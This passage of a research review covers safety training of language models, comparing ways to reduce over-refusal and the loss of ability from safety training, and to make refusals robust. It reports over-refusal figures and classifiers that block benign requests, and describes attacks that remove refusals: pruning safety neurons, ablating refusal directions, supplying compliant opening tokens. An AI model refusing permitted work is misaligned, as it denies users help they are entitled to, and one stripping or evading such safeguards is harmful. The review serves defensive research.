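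Researchers disagree on whether over-refusal is an unavoidable consequence of making models safer. In the factor analysis described earlier, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models which refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, a 2026 paper on models that reason before answering, reports that most models over-refuse markedly after safety alignment. But *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found almost no correlation (−0.032) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

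With only 21 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. That range still excludes a trade-off as strong as the one Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found, so the choice of models and tests probably matters. Both results could also be true, because making a given model more cautious may increase both kinds of refusal, while better training may let another model avoid both kinds of error.

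Some over-refusal now comes from classifiers, systems separate from the model that screen conversations and can block them. Anthropic, which uses such classifiers, reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests", but that the company is still working to reduce the classifiers' false alarms. Anthropic also says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that Fable's classifiers will continue to block some benign or borderline uses as a precaution. A blocked answer is as unhelpful to the user as a refusal, but developers can't prevent these blocks by choosing which of the model's neurons to train.

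## Other ways to make a model safer without making it less able

Li and Kim did not test whether training redundant neurons makes a model safer. Other teams have trained models to refuse harmful requests and measured how much ability the models lost. Some trained only selected parts of a model, and others restricted the direction of each change. A developer could also put the safety training in a separate component that acts only when a request seems harmful.

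### Training only selected parts

Behrouzi and colleagues designed NeST for companies that run a model on their own servers, where attackers can send prompts but can't see or change the weights. They start by giving the model harmful and ordinary prompts and recording each feed-forward neuron's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. An average over the whole prompt could hide a strong response to one telling word. For each layer, they then train a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful:

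$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h(x)+b)}}$$

Here h(x) is the list of highest activations for prompt x, w holds the probe's weight for each neuron, and b is a constant. A neuron counts as a safety neuron if its probe weight is positive and more than three standard deviations above the layer's average.

As described earlier, neurons that respond similarly share one trained adjustment. If W holds a neuron's original incoming weights and U the adjustment for its group, c, its new weights are

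$$W'_i = W_i + U_{c(i)}$$

If a layer has 60 safety neurons in three groups, and each neuron has 4,096 incoming weights, training adjusts 12,288 numbers instead of 245,760. After training, Behrouzi and colleagues add the adjustments to the original weights, so the model runs as fast as before.

The NeST experiments used about 20,000 training examples, half of them openly harmful requests with refusals and half ordinary reasoning questions with helpful answers. The test set was 1,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests disguised with role play and other tricks. Across ten text models, NeST reduced the average attack success rate from 44.5% to 1.1%. Training all the weights, 7.6 billion on average, reduced it to 1.0%. A very small version of LoRA reduced it only to 7.6%, with 4.1 million trained parameters compared with NeST's 0.4 million.

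NeST's advantage over LoRA depends on which safety classifier is the judge. Those figures come from Qwen3Guard. When Behrouzi and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 instead, the untrained models' average was only 17.0%, and it fell to 3.9% with NeST and 4.4% with LoRA. By this measure, LoRA did better on four of the ten models.

NeST also had a noticeable alignment tax. Average accuracy fell from 61.2% to 60.3% on GSM8K, from 74.0% to 69.1% on the ARC science questions and from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU. Behrouzi and colleagues call these drops minor, but Bianchi and colleagues lost less than half a point on each of their tests when they added refusals to LLaMA-7B with LoRA. The NeST experiments include no accuracy scores for LoRA or full training, so it is unclear whether selecting neurons reduced the tax. The models refused only 0.9% of 500 harmless prompts, but these were academic reasoning questions,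 which rarely sound dangerous, and they came from the same collection as the ordinary training examples.

Weiwei Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, select individual weights instead. (Weiwei Qi is not the Qi whose team studied harmless fine-tuning.) They score each weight by its expected safety impact:

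$$\mathrm{ESI}(\theta_i)=\left|\,\sigma(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial\theta_i}\,\right|$$

S is the average probability, as estimated by a judge model, that the model's answer to a harmful request is safe. The derivative is the rate at which S changes as weight i changes. The standard deviation σ estimates how far training is likely to move the weight. A weight with a derivative of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05 scores 0.01, the same as one with 0.5 and 0.02.

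The derivative is hard to calculate because a model outputs whole tokens. A tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change the answer, but occasionally it swaps one word for another. Weiwei Qi and colleagues therefore replace each token with a blend of all the possible tokens, in proportions that depend on their probabilities, so that the judge's verdict changes smoothly with the weights.

To check the scores, they added random noise to the top-scoring 1% of the weights in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attack success rate on the 400 text requests in HarmBench rose from 15.3% to 59.1%. It rose only to 15.6% with noise in a random 1% of the weights, and to 37.6% with noise in the top 1% by SNIP, one of the scores that Wei and colleagues used. GPT-4o judged the answers, and only full compliance counted as a success. Incoherent text could not count, so the result is better evidence than Li and Kim's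 keyword counts that these parts of the model matter for refusals.

In Safety Enhancement Tuning, Weiwei Qi and colleagues train only the top 1% of the weights, for 100 steps on 800 safety examples. This lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench from 41.2% to 5.2% for pretrained Llama-3-8B and from 72.4% to 7.2% for pretrained Qwen2.5-7B. Training every weight lowered the rates to 4.0% and 6.0%, respectively.

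They also report that the method hardly changed scores for mathematics, general knowledge and programming, while full training lowered them. But they measured these scores on instruction-tuned models and the safety gains on pretrained ones, so they did not show both results in the same model. For the safety results, they trained only on harmful requests paired with refusals. This could cause over-refusal, and they report no test for it.

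Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, look for parts of the model to avoid. Their units are attention heads, and they want to leave alone the heads where safety training would do the most damage to other abilities. For each head h, they calculate two gradients, which are the directions in which training would push the head's weights. One comes from harmful requests and the other from ordinary test questions. They also switch off each head in turn and record how much the model's accuracy and refusals change. The conflict score combines these measurements:

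$$C(h)=\frac{1-\cos(g_{\text{safe}},g_{\text{util}})}{2}\cdot e^{\,r_{\text{util}}-r_{\text{safe}}}$$

The fraction is 0 if the gradients point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point in opposite directions. The ranks r run from 0 to 1 and compare the head's effects on accuracy and refusals with those of other heads. A head with gradients at right angles, a utility rank of 0.9 and a safety rank of 0.1 has a score of 0.5 × e^0.8, or about 1.1. With the ranks reversed, the score would be about 0.22.

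Cai and colleagues then trained only the lowest-scoring quarter of the heads. They applied LoRA to the query matrices, which determine what information a head looks for, using 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, half of them harmless. The table gives average accuracy on four ability tests, then the average share of harmful prompts the model resisted in three safety tests. Each result is the mean of three training runs.

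| Model | Before | All heads | Random quarter | Highest-conflict quarter | Lowest-conflict quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.1 / 67.2 | 36.8 / 90.6 | 57.8 / 94.4 | 56.0 / 91.8 | 61.3 / 92.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.9 / 57.3 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 73.3 / 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.5 / 50.1 | 26.1 / 73.0 | 30.9 / 66.1 | 19.3 / 70.2 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

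This experiment showed a large alignment tax, unlike Li and Kim's. Training all the heads lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 87.4% to 20.8%. In one example, the trained model answered a question about frogs in two lakes with a wrong number and no working. Some of the loss may therefore come from a change in how the model answers rather than from lost knowledge of mathematics, although Llama's MMLU score also fell by 13 points.

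Most of the improvement over full training came from training fewer heads, regardless of which ones. Training a random quarter of the heads instead of all of them preserved about 21 points of ability in Llama and Qwen and 5 in Mistral. Choosing the lowest-conflict quarter added only 2 to 4 points, and made Llama and Mistral slightly less safe than the random choice did. Avoiding the highest-conflict heads mattered more, since training that quarter lowered ability in Qwen and Mistral by 12 to 16 points more than training a random quarter.

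The abstract's claim that the method reduces the tax "without compromising safety" holds for Llama, but in Qwen and Mistral, training only the low-conflict heads gave safety scores 7 to 8 points lower than training all the heads. The method is also slow, because scoring each head takes about a minute. Scoring all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 17 hours on a single processor.

### Whether the choice of parts matters

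The random quarter in that experiment serves as a control, which Li and Kim's freezing tests lacked. Two other studies also include a random control. The table gives attack success rates before training, after training random parts, and after training the same number of chosen parts.

| Study and purpose of training | Before | Random parts | Chosen parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiwei Qi and colleagues: add safety to Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 32.7% | 5.2% |
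| Weiwei Qi and colleagues: teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct mathematics | 15.0% | 26.1% | 15.6% |
| *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement*: add safety to Qwen3-VL-8B, harm mainly in images | 30.7% | 7.7% | 6.2% |
| *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement*: add safety to Qwen3-VL-8B, harm mainly in text | 19.6% | 7.3% | 5.5% |

The last two rows come from *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, which covers harmful requests in ten languages. Its score for a feed-forward neuron is the size of the neuron's average contribution to the module's output:

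$$I_j=\left\|\bar a_j\,w_j\right\|$$

Here ā is the neuron's average activation, and w holds its outgoing weights. The researchers took the top 3% of neurons in each layer for harmful requests and excluded any that were also in the top 3% for ordinary ones. Unlike Li and Kim's score, this one can find a neuron whose activation is steady but much higher on harmful requests. They then trained LoRA weights but blocked changes to all other neurons, so they updated only about 0.03% of the model.

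The model's existing refusals clearly depended on the chosen neurons. Switching them off raised the attack success rate from 30.7% to 51.2% when the harm was mainly in the image, and from 19.6% to 58.4% when it was mainly in the text. Switching off random neurons instead gave rates of 26.1% and 20.7%. But training random neurons achieved 94% of the safety gain for images and 87% for text. A model can therefore depend on particular neurons for its existing refusals and still learn new refusals almost as well when other neurons are trained.

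The first row of the table suggests the opposite, since training random weights did little for Llama-3-8B. The amount of training may explain the difference. Weiwei Qi and colleagues used 800 examples and a learning rate of 0.00002, while the vision-language researchers made five passes over a much larger collection at a learning rate 30 times as high. The score used by Weiwei Qi and colleagues selects weights whose changes have a large effect on safety, so training these should improve safety fastest. Random weights might catch up with longer training. Choosing the right parts would then save training time, but it wouldn't show where safety has to be located.

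The second row is more relevant to Li and Kim's freezing method. In Safety Preserving Adaptation, Weiwei Qi and colleagues freeze the safety-critical weights and teach the model a new task by training only the 10% of weights with the lowest safety scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned mathematics as well this way as when they trained a random 10% (78.0% and 77.8% accuracy), but only training the random weights did much damage to its refusals. They found the same pattern in three models and three tasks. Attack success on HarmBench rose by at most 1.1 points when they trained the lowest-scoring weights, compared with at least 8.8 points for random ones.

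This is good evidence that which weights change during harmless fine-tuning affects how much safety a model loses. It doesn't show that Li and Kim's narrow freeze works for the reason they give. Their freeze leaves about 93% of the neurons free to change, while Safety Preserving Adaptation leaves only 10% of the weights free to change. The experiment didn't include a run that froze the top 1% and trained everything else.

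The vision-language study also compared its method with ordinary LoRA. LoRA lowered the LLaVA model's score on questions about images from 47.1 to 30.0, and its score on multilingual mathematics from 59.5 to 48.0. Training only the chosen neurons raised these scores to 51.0 and 63.1. In Qwen, neither method lowered the scores. The study has no ability scores for training random neurons, so the gain for LLaVA may come from changing fewer weights, as most of the gain did in the attention-head experiment. Over-refusal increased only slightly. Qwen answered 98% of harmless XSTest prompts after training, compared with 100% before.

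### Restricting the direction of an update

A developer can also train the whole model but remove the harmful part of each change. Cai and colleagues tried this with PCGrad, an existing technique that compares the gradient for safety with the gradient for ordinary tasks and removes the part that conflicts. When they trained all of Qwen's heads, PCGrad raised average ability from 49.9% to 74.1% but lowered the safety score from 88.7% to 77.0%. That ability was slightly higher than when they trained only the low-conflict heads without PCGrad. Using PCGrad on the low-conflict heads alone gave the same average ability and a safety score of 80.4%.

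Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, remove any part of a change that would affect how the model processes ordinary text. Suppose a module has two inputs, one output and weights of (2, 1). It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, so an input of (1, 1) gives 3. Suppose also that ordinary text always produces two equal inputs, such as (1, 1) or (3, 3), and that a harmful request produces (3, 1), which gives 7.

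Suppose that safety training adds (4, 0) to the weights to raise the output for the harmful request. That output would rise from 7 to 19, but the output for (1, 1) would also rise, from 3 to 7. This change is the sum of (2, 2), which points in the same direction as the ordinary inputs, and (2, −2), which is at right angles to them. Niu and colleagues would keep only (2, −2). The weights then become (4, −1), and the ordinary inputs (1, 1) and (3, 3) still give 3 and 9. The output for the harmful request still rises, but only to 11.

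If the harmful request had also produced two equal inputs, the effect would have disappeared. The method relies on harmful requests differing from ordinary text in directions that ordinary text hardly uses.

In a real model, a module has thousands of inputs. Niu and colleagues collect the inputs that each module receives for 1,000 samples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code, and put them in the columns of a matrix K. A change Δ to the module's weights has no effect on these inputs if ΔK = 0. The changes that satisfy this condition form the null space of K. To keep a change within it, they calculate

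$$\Delta' = \Delta\,\hat U\hat U^{\top}$$

where the columns of Û are the directions that the ordinary inputs hardly use. If every module produces the same output for ordinary text, the next layer also receives the same input, so the protection carries through the whole model. Li and Kim's frozen neurons lack this protection, since their inputs can change.

The protection is only approximate. The samples contain far more tokens than a module has inputs, so ordinary text probably uses every direction at least slightly, and protecting all of them would leave nothing to train. Niu and colleagues therefore do not protect directions where the ordinary inputs fall below a small threshold. The proof also assumes that training follows the projected gradient exactly, but common training algorithms rescale the change to each weight separately, which can bring back some of what the projection removed.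 Text unlike the 1,000 samples may use unprotected directions.

They used this projection in reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers to each of about 11,000 safety prompts, a version of Llama Guard scored them, and training favoured answers that scored above the average for their prompt. The table gives some of the results before and after training. The first three rows are attack success rates, so lower is better, and the other rows measure ability.

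| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.5% → 0.2% | 13.8% → 0.5% |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.2% → 16.8% | 41.9% → 19.5% |
| ALERT | 3.8% → 1.0% | 8.6% → 0.8% |
| MMLU | 63.8% → 63.6% | 71.7% → 71.7% |
| GSM8K | 75.4% → 76.4% | 81.7% → 82.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.4% → 13.4% | 24.1% → 24.1% |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 96.2% → 93.2% | 94.4% → 94.3% |

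Direct preference optimisation on safety labels from the same collection imposed an alignment tax on Llama, lowering its GSM8K score to 62.6%, and left attack success on HarmBench at 5.7%. Qwen lost only one point on GSM8K from that training, so its stable scores are less impressive than Llama's.

Niu and colleagues also compared the projection with the usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without either, reinforcement learning made the models safe but much less able. With the penalty, the models kept their ability but lost much of the safety, since the penalty pulls a model back towards its old answers to harmful requests as well as to ordinary ones. The projection largely avoided both losses. It also added only about 4 seconds to an 81-second training step for Llama, while the penalty added 27.

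Some conflict between safety and ability remained. When Niu and colleagues built the projection from more ordinary text, the models kept more ability but became less safe. Changing the threshold also improved one and worsened the other. Developers can still choose a good balance between the two. None of the fourteen benchmarks tests harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the results would not show whether a model had started refusing them. The three-point drop in Llama's AlpacaEval score might reflect some unnecessary refusals, or just less helpful answers.

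### Treating the tax as forgetting

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that a model is trained in several stages, each with its own data and goal. Learning to refuse can therefore erase earlier abilities, much as fine-tuning on harmless data can erase refusals. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection, protects the model's performance on sample tasks rather than the output of each module.

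They choose a few small datasets to represent abilities such as reasoning, coding and truthfulness. For each one, they calculate the gradient of the loss. If training changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, the loss on dataset i changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_i \approx g_i\cdot\Delta\theta$$

This is zero when the change is at right angles to the gradient. Sun and colleagues therefore remove from each safety gradient the part that lies in the space of the ability gradients:

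$$\tilde g = g_{\text{safe}} - U\,(U^{\top}g_{\text{safe}})$$

The columns of U are perpendicular to each other and span the ability gradients. The approximation is accurate only for small changes, and the gradients shift as the model learns, so Sun and colleagues recalculate them at regular intervals.

This projection removes much less than the null-space method does. It rules out at most one direction per dataset among billions, so safety training remains almost unrestricted. It also protects abilities less, because the average loss on a mathematics dataset can hold steady while the model gets worse at some problems and better at others. And unlike a method that removes only conflicts, it discards any part of a safety update that would have improved the abilities.

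Sun and colleagues tested the method in two stages of safety training, in which the model first imitated example answers and then learned from preferences between answers. They report the average gain over the original model across tests of safety and ability. The projection increased this gain from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A large improvement in safety can hide a loss of ability in this average, so these figures don't measure how much of the tax the method removed.

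Besides forgetting, Sun and colleagues list poor training data, badly calibrated refusals, training settings and the choice of benchmarks as possible causes of the alignment tax. If a dataset teaches a model to refuse questions about killing weeds, for example, projection can't correct this unless the sample tasks include such questions.

### Switching safety on only when needed

All the methods so far change the weights that the model uses for every request, so a change made for safety is also present when someone asks for help with algebra. A developer could instead put the safety training in an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and add a gate that controls when the adapter has an effect. A gated adapter has the general form

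$$y = f(x) + g(x)\,a(x)$$

where f is the original module, a is the adapter's output and g is the gate. If the gate is 0, the module works exactly as it did before the safety training. If it is 1, the adapter has its full effect.

The difficulty becomes recognising harmful requests rather than training the model. Suppose the gate is always fully open or fully closed. If it opens by mistake for 2% of mathematics problems, accuracy can fall by at most two percentage points, even if the adapter makes the model refuse all of those problems. If it stays closed for a harmful request, the original model handles it with no extra protection. To lower an attack success rate from 30% to 1%, the gate would have to open for at least 29 of every 30 harmful requests that the original model would answer.

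A gate could work well on openly harmful requests but still miss reworded ones. Mishra and colleagues found this weakness in a detector built from a model's own harmfulness signal. Over-refusal would also depend mainly on the gate, since the adapter could make the model refuse any harmless request that opened the gate.

### Where each method places safety

Researchers who train only selected parts of a model disagree about which parts matter. Behrouzi and colleagues trained only feed-forward neurons, and Cai and colleagues trained only the query matrices of attention heads. Weiwei Qi and colleagues searched the whole model and found many of the most important weights in the middle layers, in the feed-forward modules and in the value matrices, which determine what information an attention head passes on. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward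 modules, the important weights were in the late layers. Li and Kim classed only four of Llama-2's 1,024 attention heads as safety-critical.

Training in each of these places made models safer, so the improvements don't show where safety behavior was located before training. The noise and switching-off experiments are better evidence of location because they test what existing refusals depend on.

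Behrouzi and colleagues offer some evidence that the neurons they select are stable. When they searched with two different sets of harmful prompts, the intersection over union of the selected neurons averaged 90%. Zongmin Li and colleagues found only 14% to 19% for SafeNeuron after removing utility neurons, but they required ten searches to agree, while Behrouzi and colleagues compared two. Behrouzi and colleagues also used the same ordinary prompts in both searches. Those prompts were academic questions, which differ from harmful requests in subject and style as well as harmfulness, so the probe may have found the same differences each time. When they kept the prompts the same and changed only the probe's random starting point, the overlap fell to 77%.

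The projection methods require identifying only the directions that ordinary abilities use, not where safety is. This avoids part of the problem that Ponkshe and colleagues raised when they failed to find a separate safety subspace. But they also found that harmful and mathematical prompts produce overlapping activity, which could still be a difficulty because the more directions the two share, the less safety training the null-space projection can leave in place. A gated adapter depends instead on distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones before the model answers. The safety behaviour can then be stored in any weights, including ones added to the original model.

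### Results that cannot be compared directly

Several of these methods lowered attack success below 10%, but they can't be ranked by their final rates. Even the starting rates differ between studies of the same model, as the table shows for unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Test | Study | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | Behrouzi and colleagues, with Llama Guard 3 as judge | 28.7% |
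| WildJailbreak | Weiwei Qi and colleagues | 58.0% |
| WildJailbreak | Cai and colleagues | 65.3% |
| WildJailbreak | Behrouzi and colleagues, with Qwen3Guard as judge | 69.4% |
| HarmBench | Niu and colleagues | 13.8% |
| HarmBench | Weiwei Qi and colleagues | 32.0% |

The choice of judge alone accounts for a 41-point difference in the NeST tests. Other details must matter too, because Weiwei Qi and colleagues counted only full compliance as a successful attack, yet their attack success rate on HarmBench was more than twice that of Niu and colleagues.

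A method can also look more effective just because it started with a less safe model. In the Safety Enhancement Tuning experiment, pretrained Qwen2.5-7B began at 72.4% on HarmBench, so its score could fall much further than the chat version's.

Rival methods can also do much worse in one study than in another. Weiwei Qi and colleagues found that Yiran Zhao's method of training safety neurons lowered pretrained Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 77.2% to between 47.5% and 50.9%. When Behrouzi and colleagues applied the method to the chat version, the rate fell only from 69.4% to 67.6%, and the average rate across their ten models rose.

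Ability scores also vary between experiments. Before any safety training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 73.1% of GSM8K problems in tests by Weiwei Qi and colleagues, 81.7% in tests by Niu and colleagues, and 91.0% in tests by Cai and colleagues, who used 500 of the problems and told the model to work step by step. NeST's average loss of 0.9 points on GSM8K is far smaller than the gaps between these scores, so a small alignment tax can be judged only against other scores from the same experiment.

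## Spreading safety across more neurons and more of the answer

Freezing is practical because safety-critical neurons are few, but this also makes a model's refusals easier to remove for anyone who can edit the model. Open-weight models are the most exposed because anyone can download and change their weights. In Li and Kim's pruning test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct stopped refusing most harmful requests after losing 1.4% of its neurons, but kept most of its ability.

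Jailbreaks can exploit the same concentration without editing the model. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that six kinds of jailbreak all reduced activity along the refusal direction, by up to 83%. They call refusal in current models "fail-open", like an electric lock that opens when the power is cut.

An experiment on Gemma-2-9B supports this explanation. One jailbreak succeeded on 82% of harmful requests, even after the model had trained on the safety recovery examples that Qi and colleagues proposed. The jailbreak reduced activity along the refusal direction by 96.4%. When Coalson and Hong restored that activity while the model was answering, the success rate fell to 0%. When they added a random direction of the same size instead, the rate was 80%.

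Other researchers had found that several directions control refusals, but the remaining directions don't necessarily compensate when one is removed. Coalson and Hong removed one direction at a time, calculated by two standard methods, and the average attack success rate rose to between 52% and 92.5% in the four models they tested.

### Training a model to refuse in several ways

Coalson and Hong's remedy works in rounds. In each round, they find a direction on which the model's refusals currently depend. They then train the model to refuse harmful prompts while they remove this direction, and all those from earlier rounds, from its hidden states. The model can lower its training loss only by finding another way to refuse. The loss is

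$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t \log p_\theta^{\text{removed}}(y_t)\;+\;\lambda\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta\right)$$

The first sum covers the tokens of a refusal, with the directions removed. The second covers the tokens of an answer to a harmless prompt, with nothing removed, and penalises departures from the original model's probabilities, p₀. The constant λ sets the balance between the two sums. In Gemma-2-2B, a λ of 0 gave an attack success rate of 0.1%, but the model answered only 40.8% of harmless prompts. With a λ of 2, the attack success rate was 1.8% and the model answered 94.5% of harmless prompts. Coalson and Hong chose a λ of 1.

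They ran ten rounds on 5,000 harmful prompts, 4,500 Alpaca instructions and 200 harmless XSTest prompts. For most models, the model's original version wrote all the training answers. The table gives results before and after training, with accuracy averaged over six standard tests.

| Model | Attack success, average of six jailbreaks | XSTest prompts answered | Accuracy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
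| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 72% → 46% | 58.5% → 57.9% | 6.0 → 5.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 98% → 92% | 61.2% → 61.0% | 6.4 → 6.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 98% → 88% | 61.2% → 60.3% | 6.8 → 6.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 100% → 76% | 67.5% → 67.1% | 6.8 → 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | 94% → 96% | 68.4% → 68.0% | 7.0 → 7.1 |

The safety gains are large, and Coalson and Hong made the test harder by optimising three of the six jailbreaks afresh against each trained model. Accuracy hardly changed. Over-refusal rose more than their summary suggests. They report that the trained models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts, but this figure averages XSTest with Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions that the models nearly always answer. On XSTest alone, the average share of prompts answered fell from 92.4% to 79.6%, although the models had trained on 200 prompts from the same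 collection. The training doesn't always increase over-refusal. Granite-4.1-8B, a newer model, went from answering 94% of the XSTest prompts to answering all of them, while its attack success rate fell from 46.0% to 1.9%.

A rival method, latent adversarial training, trains a model to resist disturbances to its hidden states. Across the five models, attacks succeeded an average of 2.1% of the time with this method and 1.6% with fail-closed alignment, a difference that could be chance. But models trained with the rival method answered fewer harmless prompts, and each training step needed over five times as much computation.

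Coalson and Hong tested whether the new ways of refusing could serve as backups by removing all ten directions from the trained Llama-3-8B. Attack success rose only from 0% to 1%. They also trained a version in which each round removed only the latest direction, and its attack success rose to 97% when they removed all ten. Finding many directions was therefore not enough to make refusals redundant. But the test repeats the condition under which the first model trained, so its resistance was to be expected. Removing a single direction found by a standard method differs more from that condition, and for one of the two methods attack success on Llama-3-8B was still 17%.

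The training also made refusals harder to break by interfering with neurons. In Coalson and Hong's tests, attacks on three of the four original models succeeded at least 85% of the time with less than an 8% loss of accuracy. The trained models lost about 19% before attacks succeeded that often. Coalson and Hong judged answers by their opening phrases, so they may have counted nonsense from badly damaged models as successful attacks, and the trained models may have been more robust than the figures suggest.

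### Switching off safety neurons during training

In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) use an existing detection method to find a model's safety neurons and rank them by importance. They freeze all of these neurons and switch off the most important ones. As training continues, they switch off further groups at regular intervals until none are active. At the end they switch them all back on, so the model has its original safety neurons as well as whatever has replaced them.

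They switch off the most important neurons first because a model that still refuses well has little to learn. They don't switch off all the safety-critical neurons at once because that would remove most of the model's safety and some of its ability before training began.

The training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares a preferred answer, y⁺, with a rejected one, y⁻:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

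π-θ is the probability from the model being trained, π-ref is the probability from a fixed reference copy, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the model makes the safe answer more probable and the harmful answer less probable than the reference copy does. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko used 1,000 such pairs, 850 Alpaca instructions and 150 harmless XSTest prompts.

They tested four models. The first three columns of results in the table give scores averaged over 313 malicious prompts, from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (specific and convincing harmful help). The last column gives the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled.

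| Model | Neurons removed, method used in training | Neurons removed, different method | Refusal direction removed | Ten kinds of jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% |

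The middle two columns make it unlikely that the models learned to resist only the detection method used in their training, although Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 remained fairly vulnerable to the other method. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also tripled the number of removal rounds, to imitate an attacker who knows about the defence. The scores rose to between 0.25 and 0.39, still far below those of the original models.

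As a control, they ran the same preference training on Gemma-2-2B with no neurons switched off, which lowered the score in the first column from 0.71 to 0.52. Switching off random neurons gave 0.50, switching off all the safety neurons at once gave 0.38, and switching them off gradually gave 0.23. About 40% of the reduction with gradual switching therefore came from the preference training, and most of the rest depended on choosing safety neurons. However, the result is sensitive to the training settings. Four passes over the data gave 0.32, and one pass gave 0.45.

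Over-refusal hardly changed: the original models refused 2 to 5 of 100 harmless XSTest prompts, and the trained models refused 1 to 4. As in Coalson and Hong's study, the training data included other XSTest prompts. The average change in utility, excluding TruthfulQA, ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.3. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose by 9 to 14 points. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko used no dedicated mathematics or programming test.

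Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's comparison with an older defence, Circuit Breaker, shows that a model can resist jailbreaks without resisting editing. Circuit Breaker trains a model to divert its hidden states when they begin to lead towards harmful text. On Llama-3-8B, it did slightly better than Addition by Subtraction against the ten kinds of jailbreak (16.1% versus 17.8%). But when Dashtbani and Dmitrienko removed neurons by the method not used in training, Circuit Breaker scored 0.79, almost as bad as the original model's 0.84, while Addition by Subtraction scored 0.03.

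### Safety beyond the opening words

Spreading refusal across more neurons doesn't ensure that it extends through more of the answer. Coalson and Hong also tested their trained models by supplying the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer. The attack succeeded on at most 5.5% of requests with Gemma and Qwen, but on 83.5% to 87.5% with Llama-3-8B. Qi and colleagues traced this weakness to safety training's focus on the first few tokens. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that the feed-forward modules still push towards refusal mainly at the start of the answer, whether or not the model reasons first.

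In NC State's release, Li says that superficial safety alignment "makes it possible for users to circumvent safety features". Freezing does not correct this, but Li and Kim tried to in an earlier paper, *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (2025). They add a special token at the start of the input and train the model to use it to classify the conversation as benign or malicious. They repeat the classification as the model writes, which was the goal they had set in their hypothesis paper.

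The classification affects the answer because the model can use the special token's hidden state as it generates text. The system also inserts the beginning of a refusal if the classification changes from benign to malicious and stays there for a set number of steps, and the model then completes the refusal with an explanation. After labeling a request benign, the classifier uses only the latest ten tokens, so that a harmless opening doesn't keep it from detecting harmful text later.

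Li and Kim pretrained Llama-2-7B further on Wikipedia, then trained it on 29,600 examples, half of them malicious. The table compares its attack success rates with those of three models without the classifier. They trained two of those three on the same examples and gave one of the two an extra stage of preference training.

| Attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | With preference training | Meta's chat model | With classifier |
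|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant opening supplied, AdvBench | 92.7% | 12.1% | 39.6% | 0.4% |
| Compliant opening supplied, HEx-PHI | 92.7% | 21.5% | 60.9% | 1.2% |
| Optimised string added to request | 41% | 14% | 28% | 0% |
| Request hidden in nested stories | 38% | 0% | 36% | 2% |

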